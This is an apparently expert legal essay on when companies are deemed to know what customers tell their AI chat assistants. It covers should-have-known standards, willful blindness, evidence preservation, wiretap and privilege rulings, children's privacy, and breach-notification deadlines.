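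The proposal is also meant to be stricter than ordinary reasonableness. Diamantis would call a conclusion obvious only if a large majority of comparable companies could draw it with relatively little effort. This makes sense for criminal law, the article's main subject, where a finding of knowledge can turn a lawful act into a crime. The standard would be too demanding for a negligence claim by a customer whose house burned down.

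Comparing a company with its peers works badly when the whole industry is slow to take a precaution. If no heater retailer checks its chats for hazards, none of them looks unusual. American negligence law has addressed this problem since *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932, a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tugs didn't carry reliable radios either, but the appeals court held the owners responsible, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. A retailer that could have had hazard reports forwarded to its safety team, but didn't, is in a rather similar position.

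### Judging the design instead of the knowledge

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should largely avoid questions about an AI system's state of mind. They reason that current systems lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention could protect the use of AI from liability. They want the law to hold AI systems to objective standards, which in practice means requiring the people and companies behind them to take reasonable care and reduce risks.

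Ayres and Balkin's libel example shows how far their approach would depart from *Walters*. They think the actual malice rule exists to keep people from being frightened out of discussing public issues. Because programs can't be frightened, Ayres and Balkin would treat a chatbot's false statement more like an injury from a badly designed product. In the heater case, a court would ask whether a careful retailer would have let its assistant process refunds for melted plugs without passing the reports to anyone, and it would hardly matter whether the retailer "knew" about them.

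A should-have-known standard is attractive where the underlying rule is about reasonable care. It can't replace knowledge where a statute expressly requires it. Congress sometimes requires actual knowledge to spare companies a duty to investigate, as it did for general-audience websites in children's privacy law. In those cases, any change to the standard should come from legislators.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people who made and deployed it, without treating the system as a legal person. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to make predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They combine this with a graph of how people, companies and AI systems contributed to the harm, which a court could use to divide responsibility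 among developers, deployers and users.

The refund assistant would provide plenty of evidence of this kind. The retailer set it up to close refund requests and gave it no way to report a danger, although the model could very probably have recognized one. This is strong evidence of how much care the retailer took, but much weaker evidence of foresight, because the model's ability to recognize a melted plug as dangerous doesn't show that anyone at the retailer foresaw melted plugs. Showing a deployer's state of mind requires separate evidence, such as test results that the deployer saw before launch.

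### Hindsight, volume and good records

After a fire, an investigator can type "melted plug" into the archive and find the customer's message in a second. The easy search makes the retailer's ignorance look worse than it was, because before the fire nobody knew to search for plugs. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, only 24% of people judging in advance thought a flood likely enough to require a city to take a precaution against it, but 57% of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

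Hindsight is a serious problem for any "should have known" test, and particularly for Perrier's score, which measures how easily a company could establish one specified proposition. After an accident, it is obvious which proposition to specify. A fairer test would use a search that the retailer had reason to run before the accident, such as one for any report of fire, smoke or burning. It would also judge each message as it looked on the day it arrived, much as German law does when deciding whether a company should have stored something. "The plug melted" would easily pass this test, but "The heater smells a bit when it's new" probably wouldn't, even if the smell later turned out to have been an early sign of the same defect.

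The objection that there are too many conversations to check is much weaker than it used to be. If the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations average 1,000 tokens each and a small model costs $0.50 per million tokens, scanning all of them costs $5 a day. Checking the results costs more. The classifier described earlier, with its 1% false alarm rate, would give an employee about 104 flags a day to look at, or roughly three and a half hours of work at two minutes each. For a company selling electric heaters, this seems a reasonable amount of work to find four or five hazard reports. It might not be for a company whose chats almost never reveal anything dangerous, and the work multiplies if the company has to look for dozens of kinds of information. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress wanted government contractors to have only a "limited duty to inquire", and other businesses can fairly ask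 for a limit too.

The hardest objection to these tests is that they can penalize companies for keeping good records. Diamantis observes that monitoring can leave a company worse off, because the information it gathers to prevent wrongdoing can also supply the knowledge that makes its conduct criminal. In Perrier's framework, better search tools can raise a company's score but never lower it. One retailer might keep a searchable archive of its chats while a competitor that receives the same complaint deletes its chats every night. If the law counts whatever a company holds and can readily find, only the first retailer should have known about the plug, because the second has deleted the complaint.

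Tests based on routines work better here than tests based on searching an archive. The competitor had the message for a day, and a reasonable routine would have passed it to the safety team before the nightly deletion, so the deletion gives the competitor no advantage under the Uniform Commercial Code's approach. (Whether deleting chats to avoid learning about hazards amounts to willful blindness is a separate question.) The first retailer may even be better off, because it can use its records to prove that its routine normally works.

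The first retailer still faces a practical disadvantage under any legal test. An injured customer can get its transcripts in a lawsuit and count the earlier complaints about the same plug. A customer suing the competitor, which has no transcripts, would have to prove that anyone had complained before.

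## Is it willful blindness not to keep or read the conversations?

A company that deletes its chats or never reads them is usually not willfully blind. It is willfully blind only if someone there believes a particular fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A retailer that deletes its chats every night might or might not meet that test, depending on what its managers suspected when they chose nightly deletion. The answer matters most under statutes that require actual knowledge, because willful blindness can often substitute for it.

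### From a hidden compartment to a deep fryer

The doctrine comes from criminal law. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States after a stranger offered him $100 to do it. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. The man testified that he had noticed the compartment but didn't know what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth is as culpable as one who knows it.

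*Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) brought the doctrine of willful blindness into civil patent law. Pentalpha copied a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB and supplied the copies for sale in the United States. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Pentalpha chose to copy an overseas model, knowing it wouldn't carry US patent markings. Pentalpha also asked an attorney to check for patents without mentioning that its fryer was a copy.

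The Court set two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must actually think the fact is very likely true, and must deliberately act to avoid finding out. A court can't assume the defendant thought so just because a reasonable person would have. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes the Court's contrast with recklessness and negligence. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but didn't. The Court also rejected the lower court's test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, partly because it didn't require an active effort to avoid knowing.

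A retail manager who never wonders whether customers report dangers to the assistant is at most negligent. A manager who realizes that they might, and does nothing, may be reckless. To be willfully blind, the manager would have to do something like order a folder of complaints deleted unopened because it almost certainly describes melting plugs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could affect every federal criminal case that requires proof of knowledge. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy. His objection still has some force where a legislature chose "actual knowledge" to spare companies from investigating.

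*In re Aimster* (2003) is the closest older case to a chatbot deployer's situation. Aimster ran a service for swapping music files and encrypted the transfers, then argued that it couldn't know what its users were copying. The appeals court held that a service can't gain immunity by using encryption to shield itself from knowledge of unlawful use. But the court didn't treat encryption as suspicious in itself, and it had plenty of other evidence. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples, and its $4.95-a-month club offered easy downloads of the songs users shared most. A retailer that encrypts or deletes ordinary support chats has done nothing comparable.

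### What does the company have to believe?

Whether the retailer believes a fact is highly probable depends on how a court defines that fact. About one in 2,000 of its conversations reports a hazard, so nobody there has reason to think that any particular unread one does. But the retailer has 10,000 conversations a day, so a manager who has seen the weekly figures knows that the chance of at least one hazard report on a given day is over 99%.

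That belief may be enough if the duty is to have a process for handling hazard reports, but it fits poorly with a duty that depends on a specific defect. Suppose one hazard report in 100 concerned a melted plug on this model. The chance of at least one such report would be about 5% on any given day and about 99% over 90 days. But a manager could hardly work this out without already knowing that these plugs melt, in which case the retailer would know of the defect without any finding of willful blindness.

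Classifier flags can supply the missing belief about a particular chat. Most flags from the classifier with the 1% false alarm rate were wrong, so ignoring one of them isn't ignoring a probable hazard, but a whole day's flags would almost certainly include a real one. Most flags from the more accurate version were right, and an employee who understood this and refused to open a chat flagged "melted plug" would come close to meeting both requirements.

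### Four ways of not finding out

Suppose first that the retailer adopts zero retention to protect customers' privacy, before anyone has complained about a heater. This is very unlikely to be willful blindness, since nobody suspected a defect and the retailer had another reason to delete the chats. But privacy explains only the deletion. The assistant could still send the safety team the heater's model number and a one-line description of the fault before the transcript is deleted. If managers know that hazard reports arrive every day and block even these summaries, privacy is a much less convincing explanation.

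A retailer with mixed motives can't be sure that the legitimate one will be a complete defense either. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), the appeals court that had decided *Jewell* held that prosecutors don't have to prove a defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later. Deliberately avoiding the truth was enough, although the court accepted that a choice made under coercion or in an emergency isn't deliberate.

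The second case looks much worse. The product team reads 40 complaints about hot plugs in September, and in October the retailer cuts chat retention from a year to a day. The team has grounds to believe that later chats will contain more such complaints, and the retailer has taken a deliberate step that makes them harder to find. The retailer already knows about the September complaints, so willful blindness would matter mainly for later reports, such as the first of a plug melting completely.

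The person who had the suspicion might not be the person who changed the setting, though. If an engineer cut retention to reduce storage costs and had never heard about the plugs, it would be hard to call that avoidance, whatever the product team suspected.

In the third case, the retailer switches off its hazard classifier. Whether this is willful blindness depends largely on how well the classifier worked. An employee who spends hours every day opening false alarms has a decent reason to want something better. Perrier gives filtering out alerts from a well-calibrated compliance model as an example of willful blindness, and switching off an accurate hazard classifier without replacing it would be similar. A competitor that never installed a classifier is safer under this doctrine because it took no action to avoid learning about hazards. This is unfair to the company that tried to detect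 them, which is a reason for courts to insist on real proof of motive.

Perrier would also find willful blindness where a company deliberately declines to run a cheap, reliable search. In one example, a financial firm has learned from its regulator which transaction patterns suggest sanctions evasion, and a manager tells staff not to run new screens until the next audit. That fits *Global-Tech* fairly well because the manager had a specific warning and gave an instruction not to look. But the low cost of a search doesn't by itself show that anyone believed there was something to find.

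Finally, a deployer might never ask its provider for logs. This is the weakest of the four cases for willful blindness, since not asking is usually just inaction. The provider may have nothing left to hand over after 30 days, and the deployer may have its own copy. The case would be stronger if the provider offered to send safety alerts and the deployer told it not to.

An omission can still be good evidence of willful blindness when it undermines an inquiry that the company itself started. Pentalpha asked its attorney for a patent check but withheld the fact that would have made the check useful. A retailer that commissioned a safety review of its heaters but withheld the chat transcripts from the reviewers would be open to the same inference.

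Courts would have to infer the reason for each choice from records such as these:

| Choice | Evidence of a legitimate reason | Evidence of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | The policy predates the complaints and covers all chats | The retailer keeps sales chats and deletes only complaints |
| Shorter retention after complaints | A dated plan for the change from before the first complaint | An email linking the change to the complaints |
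| Classifier switched off | Test results showing too many false alarms, and work on a replacement | Good test results, no replacement, and an awkward finding the week before |
| Provider's logs never requested | The retailer already has its own transcripts | An employee proposed asking, and a manager refused because of what the logs might show |

### Laws that do not require monitoring

Under the explicit terms of several statutes, companies don't have to look for illegal material. Section 512(m) of US copyright law lets online services keep their protection from liability without monitoring for infringement or seeking out signs of it. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on intermediary services, such as sites that host users' posts. 18 U.S.C. 2258A requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once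 they have actual knowledge of it, but under subsection (f) they don't have to monitor users or scan for it.

These rules don't permit willful blindness. In the YouTube case, the appeals court read section 512(m) as ruling out a general duty to monitor, but held that willful blindness could still show knowledge of specific infringements. A site can therefore decline to search all its videos, but it can't refuse to open an email because it is fairly sure the email identifies a pirated video.

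The retailer can't rely on any of these provisions in the heater case, because none of them deals with dangerous products. The reasons behind them don't carry over well either. Legislators worried about making companies inspect what users say to one another or to the public. For subsection (f), there is also a constitutional worry that if Congress required providers to search, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude what they found without a warrant. But a customer who writes to a retailer about its heater usually wants the retailer to read the message. The reasons apply better to a general-purpose chatbot, where people write about their health, families and crimes without expecting the company's staff to read it.

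### Does looking create liability?

Companies have worried about this at least since *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user posted on one of Prodigy's online bulletin boards that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and used screening software and volunteer board leaders to enforce its content rules. The New York trial court decided that this control made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for users' posts even if it hadn't known about them. A few years earlier, another court had found that CompuServe wasn't liable for defamatory material it hadn't reviewed and didn't know about. Under these rulings, a service could reduce its legal risk by moderating less.

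Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating online services as the publishers of other people's content and separately protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act is narrower. Intermediary services don't lose their protection from liability *solely* because they voluntarily look for illegal content in good faith and with diligence.

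What a company finds affects its liability more in Europe than under section 230. Since *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), US courts have generally applied section 230 even when a service knew about a defamatory post and left it up. Under the Digital Services Act, if a hosting site's voluntary scan leads an employee to a specific illegal post, the site has to act on it promptly to keep its protection from liability. A company that looks may therefore find more that it has to act on, both in Europe and under US laws that section 230 doesn't displace, such as the one requiring companies to report child sexual abuse material.

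How much this should deter the retailer from searching depends on the standard of knowledge. Under an actual knowledge standard, searching can create a duty the retailer would not otherwise have had. Under a "should have known" standard, the retailer may be liable for the melted plug whether or not it searches, and searching at least gives it a chance to prevent a fire. The retailer also has some control over the consequences of searching, because a duty triggered by knowledge usually requires it to act on the problem, and it can do so.

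### What *Cox v. Sony* leaves of liability based on knowledge

In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* that one kind of liability doesn't follow from knowledge. Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices identifying connections people had used to pirate music. The record companies complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

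The Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider isn't liable merely because it knew about infringement and did too little about it.

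This makes willful blindness much less relevant in such cases. It can substitute for knowledge, but if a company with full knowledge wouldn't be liable, neither would one that avoided knowing. Aimster might still lose today because its tutorial and music club look like encouragement, but its encryption would matter much less.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She pointed out that an internet provider could now safely sign up a customer who says a rival disconnected him for years of piracy. Congress had offered providers protection from liability if they adopted a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and providers have little reason to seek that protection if knowledge no longer exposes them to liability. The majority answered that the protection is only a defense, and that losing it doesn't make a provider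 liable.

She would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted the infringement. She thought it hadn't, partly because each notice identified only a connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbor on the Wi-Fi could have been using. That reasoning would protect a chatbot company less, because the company often has the user's account and own words, though the majority's rule doesn't depend on this difference.

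The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. Ochoa predicts that defendants will try to extend the decision to trademark law. But *Cox* doesn't repeal statutes that impose a duty on a company because of what the company itself knows. It gives no defense to a retailer that sold a dangerous heater, because the retailer is answering for its own product. The decision also doesn't resolve whether a company infringes directly when its own model reproduces a protected article.

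### When must a company stop deleting?

Even if a company has a lawful reason to delete chats, US courts expect it to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, often before anyone files one. If a customer's lawyer writes to the retailer about a fire, the retailer has to suspend nightly deletion of chats that might be relevant to the case.

A customer might also tell a retailer's AI assistant, "My plug melted and I'm going to sue you." If the retailer deletes the chat that night without anyone reading it, both the evidence and the warning of a lawsuit are lost. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have anticipated the lawsuit, so the retailer can't safely rely on the fact that no one read the chat.

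Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits the consequences of losing chats. It applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and can't restore or replace it. A judge can order measures to cure any harm to the other side. The harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost chats were unfavorable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, not just that it was careless.

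In *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered data from most consumer ChatGPT plans and ordinary API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It didn't affect zero-retention API traffic, because OpenAI never stored it.

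OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the duty to keep new logs, except those from accounts linked to certain websites. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of September 26 but still required OpenAI to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

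The parties then disputed what OpenAI had to hand over. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to produce 20 million anonymized conversations. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued and kept deleting them after the May order. They say OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations in the 20 million sample because of continuing deletions.

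The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs. In May 2025 an OpenAI witness declared that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. The publishers say the same witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search its logs and had already compiled more than 80 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It is unclear whether the judge had ruled on the sanctions motion by late 2026.

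These are one side's allegations in a copyright case, but any deployer that claims ignorance could face a similar dispute. If the retailer tells a court that it could not practically find hazard reports, the customer's lawyers will ask how its engineers and marketing staff searched the same chats. A tool that finds every customer who mentioned a competitor's heater could probably also have found the customers who mentioned smoke.

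### Zero retention as a legal strategy

The ChatGPT order makes zero retention look attractive to a company's lawyers, since a court can't order a company to preserve what it never stored. A company that adopts zero retention before any dispute, for an honest reason, will usually be within its rights, unless another law requires it to keep logs. If it switches after a lawsuit becomes likely, it would risk being accused of intending to destroy evidence.

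But not keeping the conversations doesn't remove every record. Customers can keep screenshots, and refund records may show a cluster of returns for one heater. The retailer also gives up evidence that might help it. Suppose the assistant told a customer to unplug the heater at once, but the customer kept using it until it started a fire. If the customer denies receiving the warning, the retailer may have no way to prove that the assistant gave it.

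## What do privacy laws say about information only a machine has processed?

Several US courts have accepted, at least in early rulings, that software can invade a person's privacy by processing their messages even if nobody ever sees them. It doesn't follow that the company running the software knows what the messages contained. Rules on eavesdropping and confidentiality protect people from losing control of information, while rules on children's data and data breaches require a company to act, often only once it knows or should have known a particular fact.

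### Can software eavesdrop on a call?

The California Invasion of Privacy Act makes it illegal to read a message in transit, or to try to learn its contents, without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Helping someone else do this is also illegal, and victims can claim $5,000 per violation. If 1,000 of the heater retailer's daily chats came from Californians and each counted as a violation, one day's chats could lead to $5 million in claims.

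The retailer is a party to these conversations, so a customer can't easily accuse it of eavesdropping. It is easier to accuse the company that supplies the software. In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs had phoned businesses that used Google's AI for call centers, which can talk to callers itself or transcribe the call and suggest replies to a human worker. The businesses named in the lawsuit included Verizon and Home Depot (Top Class Actions, 2025). Google argued that it had merely supplied "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder" (MediaPost, *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*), which a business can use to tape its own calls without letting an outsider listen in.

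ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes two tests that courts use to decide whether a vendor is an outsider. The extension test treats a vendor as an outsider only if it uses the data for its own purposes, while the capability test requires only that it could. The judge chose the capability test and let the case continue in February 2025. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business agreed, which made it plausible that Google had the capability, whether or not it had ever used the data that way.

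Suppose the retailer's contract lets its vendor train on the heater chats, but the vendor never has. The vendor is an outsider under the capability test but an extension of the retailer under the other test. If the contract forbids training and the vendor keeps nothing, the vendor has a decent argument under both tests that it is an extension of the retailer.

Google also argued that the plaintiffs had accused its software, which is not a "person". The judge rejected this, reasoning that Google is legally a person and acted through its technology. The judge also found that the plaintiffs had alleged enough at this stage to claim that Google read messages in transit, because they said it transcribed calls and identified callers' intent in real time.

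This ruling supports the view that a company can learn what a message means through its software. It doesn't require treating the software as an agent, because if a program is only a tool, the company using it is doing the reading. But the ruling probably wouldn't help the customer with the melted plug much under an actual knowledge standard. The California law also covers attempts to read a message, so a plaintiff can win without showing that anyone became aware of its contents. The judge also had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

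Another California judge adopted the capability test in August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a customer who phoned Domino's to order a pizza and thought she was talking to an employee. She alleged that the company ConverseNow had routed the call through its servers and recorded her name, address and card details. Other courts have been less receptive, and Holland & Knight (2026) finds no clear rule in the early cases on generative AI, with rulings for both plaintiffs and defendants.

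### Does Google read your email?

Judge Richard Posner argued the opposite in a 2005 newspaper article about government surveillance. He said that a computer sifting through messages can't invade anyone's privacy because it isn't sentient, and that the sifting protects privacy by keeping most messages from human readers.

Chopra and White reject the defense that only software saw the data. They judge a program by what it is "both able and empowered to do" with the information. On this view, a spam filter that can only move a message to another folder is fairly harmless, but a program that reads the same message and can add "recently divorced" to an advertising profile is not, even if no employee ever opens the profile.

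This is close to the capability test, but the difference matters in *Ambriz*. Although Google was technically able to use the calls, its terms required the business's permission, so it may not yet have been empowered to use them. The judge's version of the test is easier for plaintiffs to meet.

Posner is right that a person usually suffers less when a machine scans an email than when a neighbor reads it. His argument is strongest when the machine discards nearly everything and can do little with the rest. It is much weaker for a chatbot that can remember what a user told it, use the information months later, and send it to other companies' software.

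### A file match that no employee checked

US courts disagree about whether a machine recognizing a file counts as a person looking at it. Google compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of images that its staff have identified as child sexual abuse material. Its system matched four images that Luke Wilson had attached to emails, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. A government agent then opened them without a warrant.

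Police generally don't need a warrant to repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need one to go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a government agent went further by viewing images that Google had reported, because the report gave only a general label for the images and the agent saw exactly what they showed. A Google employee had once viewed matching images, but that didn't help the government because those weren't Wilson's files.

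The Fifth Circuit had ruled the other way in 2018, as had the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020). The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a reliable match made the file's contents virtually certain, so an officer who opened it learned little new. The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in 2024 but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

None of these courts decided what Google *knew*. But the Sixth Circuit's reasoning better supports treating a machine's output as knowledge, and it depends heavily on accuracy. A fingerprint match identifies a near-certain copy of something a person has already viewed and classified. Only about 4% of the flags from the retailer's cheaper hazard classifier were correct, and no person had seen anything like the particular message before. Even a court that followed *Miller* would have little reason to treat such a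 flag as equivalent to reading the chat.

### Telling a chatbot a secret

In the privilege cases, the user is the one who loses protection by sharing information with a machine. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner's lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents, partly because he had typed in information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them.

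In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that Heppner's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy said that the company collected users' inputs, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Even if some of the information had been privileged, the judge found that Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by telling any other outsider.

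The judge didn't ask whether anyone at Anthropic had read the chats, because a secret can lose its protection as soon as its owner gives it to someone who is free to pass it on. So *Heppner* is weak support for the idea that Anthropic knew what Heppner had typed. He might also have lost the privilege by leaving the papers in a sealed box with a friend who was free to open it, even if the friend never looked.

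In an aside more relevant to agency law, Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Rakoff didn't have to decide this, and a court could protect a lawyer's tools without deciding that a program can be an agent. Still, the aside suggests that judges may be willing to compare software to a human assistant when doing so serves a rule's purpose.

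Shortly before, a magistrate judge in Michigan had reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, the judge held that the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, covered the ChatGPT queries of a person without a lawyer. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because work-product protection generally survives disclosure to an outsider unless the material is likely to reach the opponent, while attorney-client privilege usually doesn't. But the Michigan judge described ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, whereas the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends *Heppner* on the ground that a chatbot takes part in the conversation.

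The *Heppner* ruling also depends on the product involved. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the court did not decide what would happen with a non-public tool or a different privacy policy. A business service that can't train on chats or disclose them freely would give the user a better claim to confidentiality.

### A child who says she is eleven

Other privacy duties apply only when the operator knows a particular fact. Suppose an eleven-year-old girl writes to a general-purpose assistant, "I'm 11 and my teacher is mean." The assistant isn't aimed at children, so the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies only if the operator has actual knowledge that she is under 13. If it does, it must get a parent's verifiable consent or stop collecting her information and delete what it has. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

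The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes found actual knowledge without identifying a person who noticed a child's age. In 2014 Yelp paid $450,000 to settle claims that its app had let several thousand children register after they entered birth dates showing they were under 13. The FTC treated the birth dates as giving Yelp actual knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with *Sulyma*, where the Supreme Court required real awareness, but Yelp settled, so no court tested the theory. The FTC's reasoning is still easy to understand, because an operator that asks for someone's age and ignores the answer has little basis for saying it didn't know.

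The girl's remark is different because nobody asked for it. FTC staff guidance covers a similar case, in which a child mentions her age in a post on a general-audience site. The operator may have actual knowledge if it monitors posts, if a responsible member of its organization sees the post, or if someone such as a parent alerts it. A company whose software scans every chat for signs of danger arguably "monitors" them, but the staff wrote this guidance for message boards and probably had human moderators in mind.

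The answer therefore depends a lot on how the company got the information:

| How the company learns her age | Actual knowledge under COPPA? |
|---|---|
| She enters a 2015 birth date when signing up | Very likely, on the FTC's approach to Yelp |
| The assistant asks how old she is and she answers | Likely, since the company's own product asked |
| She mentions it in a chat that nobody reads | Uncertain, and probably not if the software does nothing with it |
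| The assistant saves "user is 11" to its memory | Considerably more likely than if it only appears in the chat |
| Her mother tells a support worker | Yes |

Once software has saved "user is 11" as a memory and uses it to simplify later answers, the entry works much like the birth date in Yelp's registration records. A company would find it awkward to argue that it knew her age well enough to adjust her algebra lessons but not well enough to ask her parents. The same applies if the company's age-estimation software, like the kind OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, moves her account to a version for minors. But an estimate that she is under 18 doesn't show that she is under 13.

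An age stated in a chat is also less reliable than one entered on a form. "I'm 11" might be dialogue for a short story, or a parent might have typed it on a child's behalf. A rule that treated every such sentence as actual knowledge would push companies to demand identification from many adults. A second mention, or a homework question about fifth-grade fractions, would make it much safer to infer that the user is a child.

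Starting January 1, 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as enacted in 2025, requires operating systems and app stores to send apps a signal giving the user's age range. A developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the age range, even if no employee sees the signal or the developer willfully disregards it. Utah and Texas have also passed laws requiring app stores to share age information with developers.

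The California law also deals with conflicting evidence. If the girl uses her mother's tablet, the signal may identify her as an adult. But if the developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user is a different age, it must rely on that information instead. One remark in a chat might not meet that standard, but a saved memory and a month of fifth-grade homework could. The law doesn't specify whether information that only a model has processed counts as information the developer has.

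Recent lawsuits against OpenAI raise related questions. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse it, among other things, of using children's data without proper consent and not taking appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. A proposed class action filed the day before includes a 12-year-old plaintiff. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint says children can open an account by giving their names, stating that they are at least 13 and clicking "Continue".

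The class action may reveal little about actual knowledge. Individuals can't sue under COPPA, and the plaintiffs argue instead that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors and that OpenAI unjustly enriched itself with their data. These claims don't obviously depend on whether OpenAI knew anyone's age. Under FTC guidance, an operator can generally rely on the age a user enters at sign-up, even a false one, until the operator learns otherwise. What a child later told the chatbot would matter under that rule.

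### A breach reported to a hospital's assistant

An unread message is a much weaker excuse under US health privacy law. The breach notification rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organizations to notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering a breach. Under 45 CFR 164.404, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the organization knew of it or would have known of it through reasonable diligence.

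Say a patient tells a hospital's AI assistant on March 1, "Your portal is showing me someone else's test results." The assistant apologizes and explains how to log out. An employee finds the message on April 20. If the 60 days start then, the hospital has until June 19. But with reasonable diligence, the hospital would probably have passed the message to its privacy office within a couple of days. If so, the breach counts as discovered by March 3, and the deadline is May 2.

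The rule also treats the hospital as knowing what any member of its workforce or any agent knows, or would have known through reasonable diligence, apart from the person who committed the breach. It refers to a "person" and to the federal common law of agency, so the chatbot probably doesn't count, but the company that runs it might. If that company is the hospital's agent and one of its employees reads the message, the hospital's deadline runs from that day. If the company is an independent contractor, the deadline normally runs from the day it tells the hospital. How much control the hospital has over the company's work can therefore change the deadline.

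### When does a company become "aware" under the GDPR?

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must notify the regulator of a personal data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.) This deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the breach, unlike the deadline for answering a person's request for a copy of their data, which runs from receipt.

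Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, a company is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. It can investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin. In one example, an outsider tells a company that they accidentally received a customer's data and provides evidence. The Board says this clear evidence leaves no doubt that the company is aware.

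A customer could do this by uploading a screenshot to a chatbot. The guidelines don't address whether evidence has been "presented" to the company if only software has processed it. A vaguer message, such as "I think someone hacked my account", would usually justify an investigation first, but a company can't investigate a report that its assistant never passes on.

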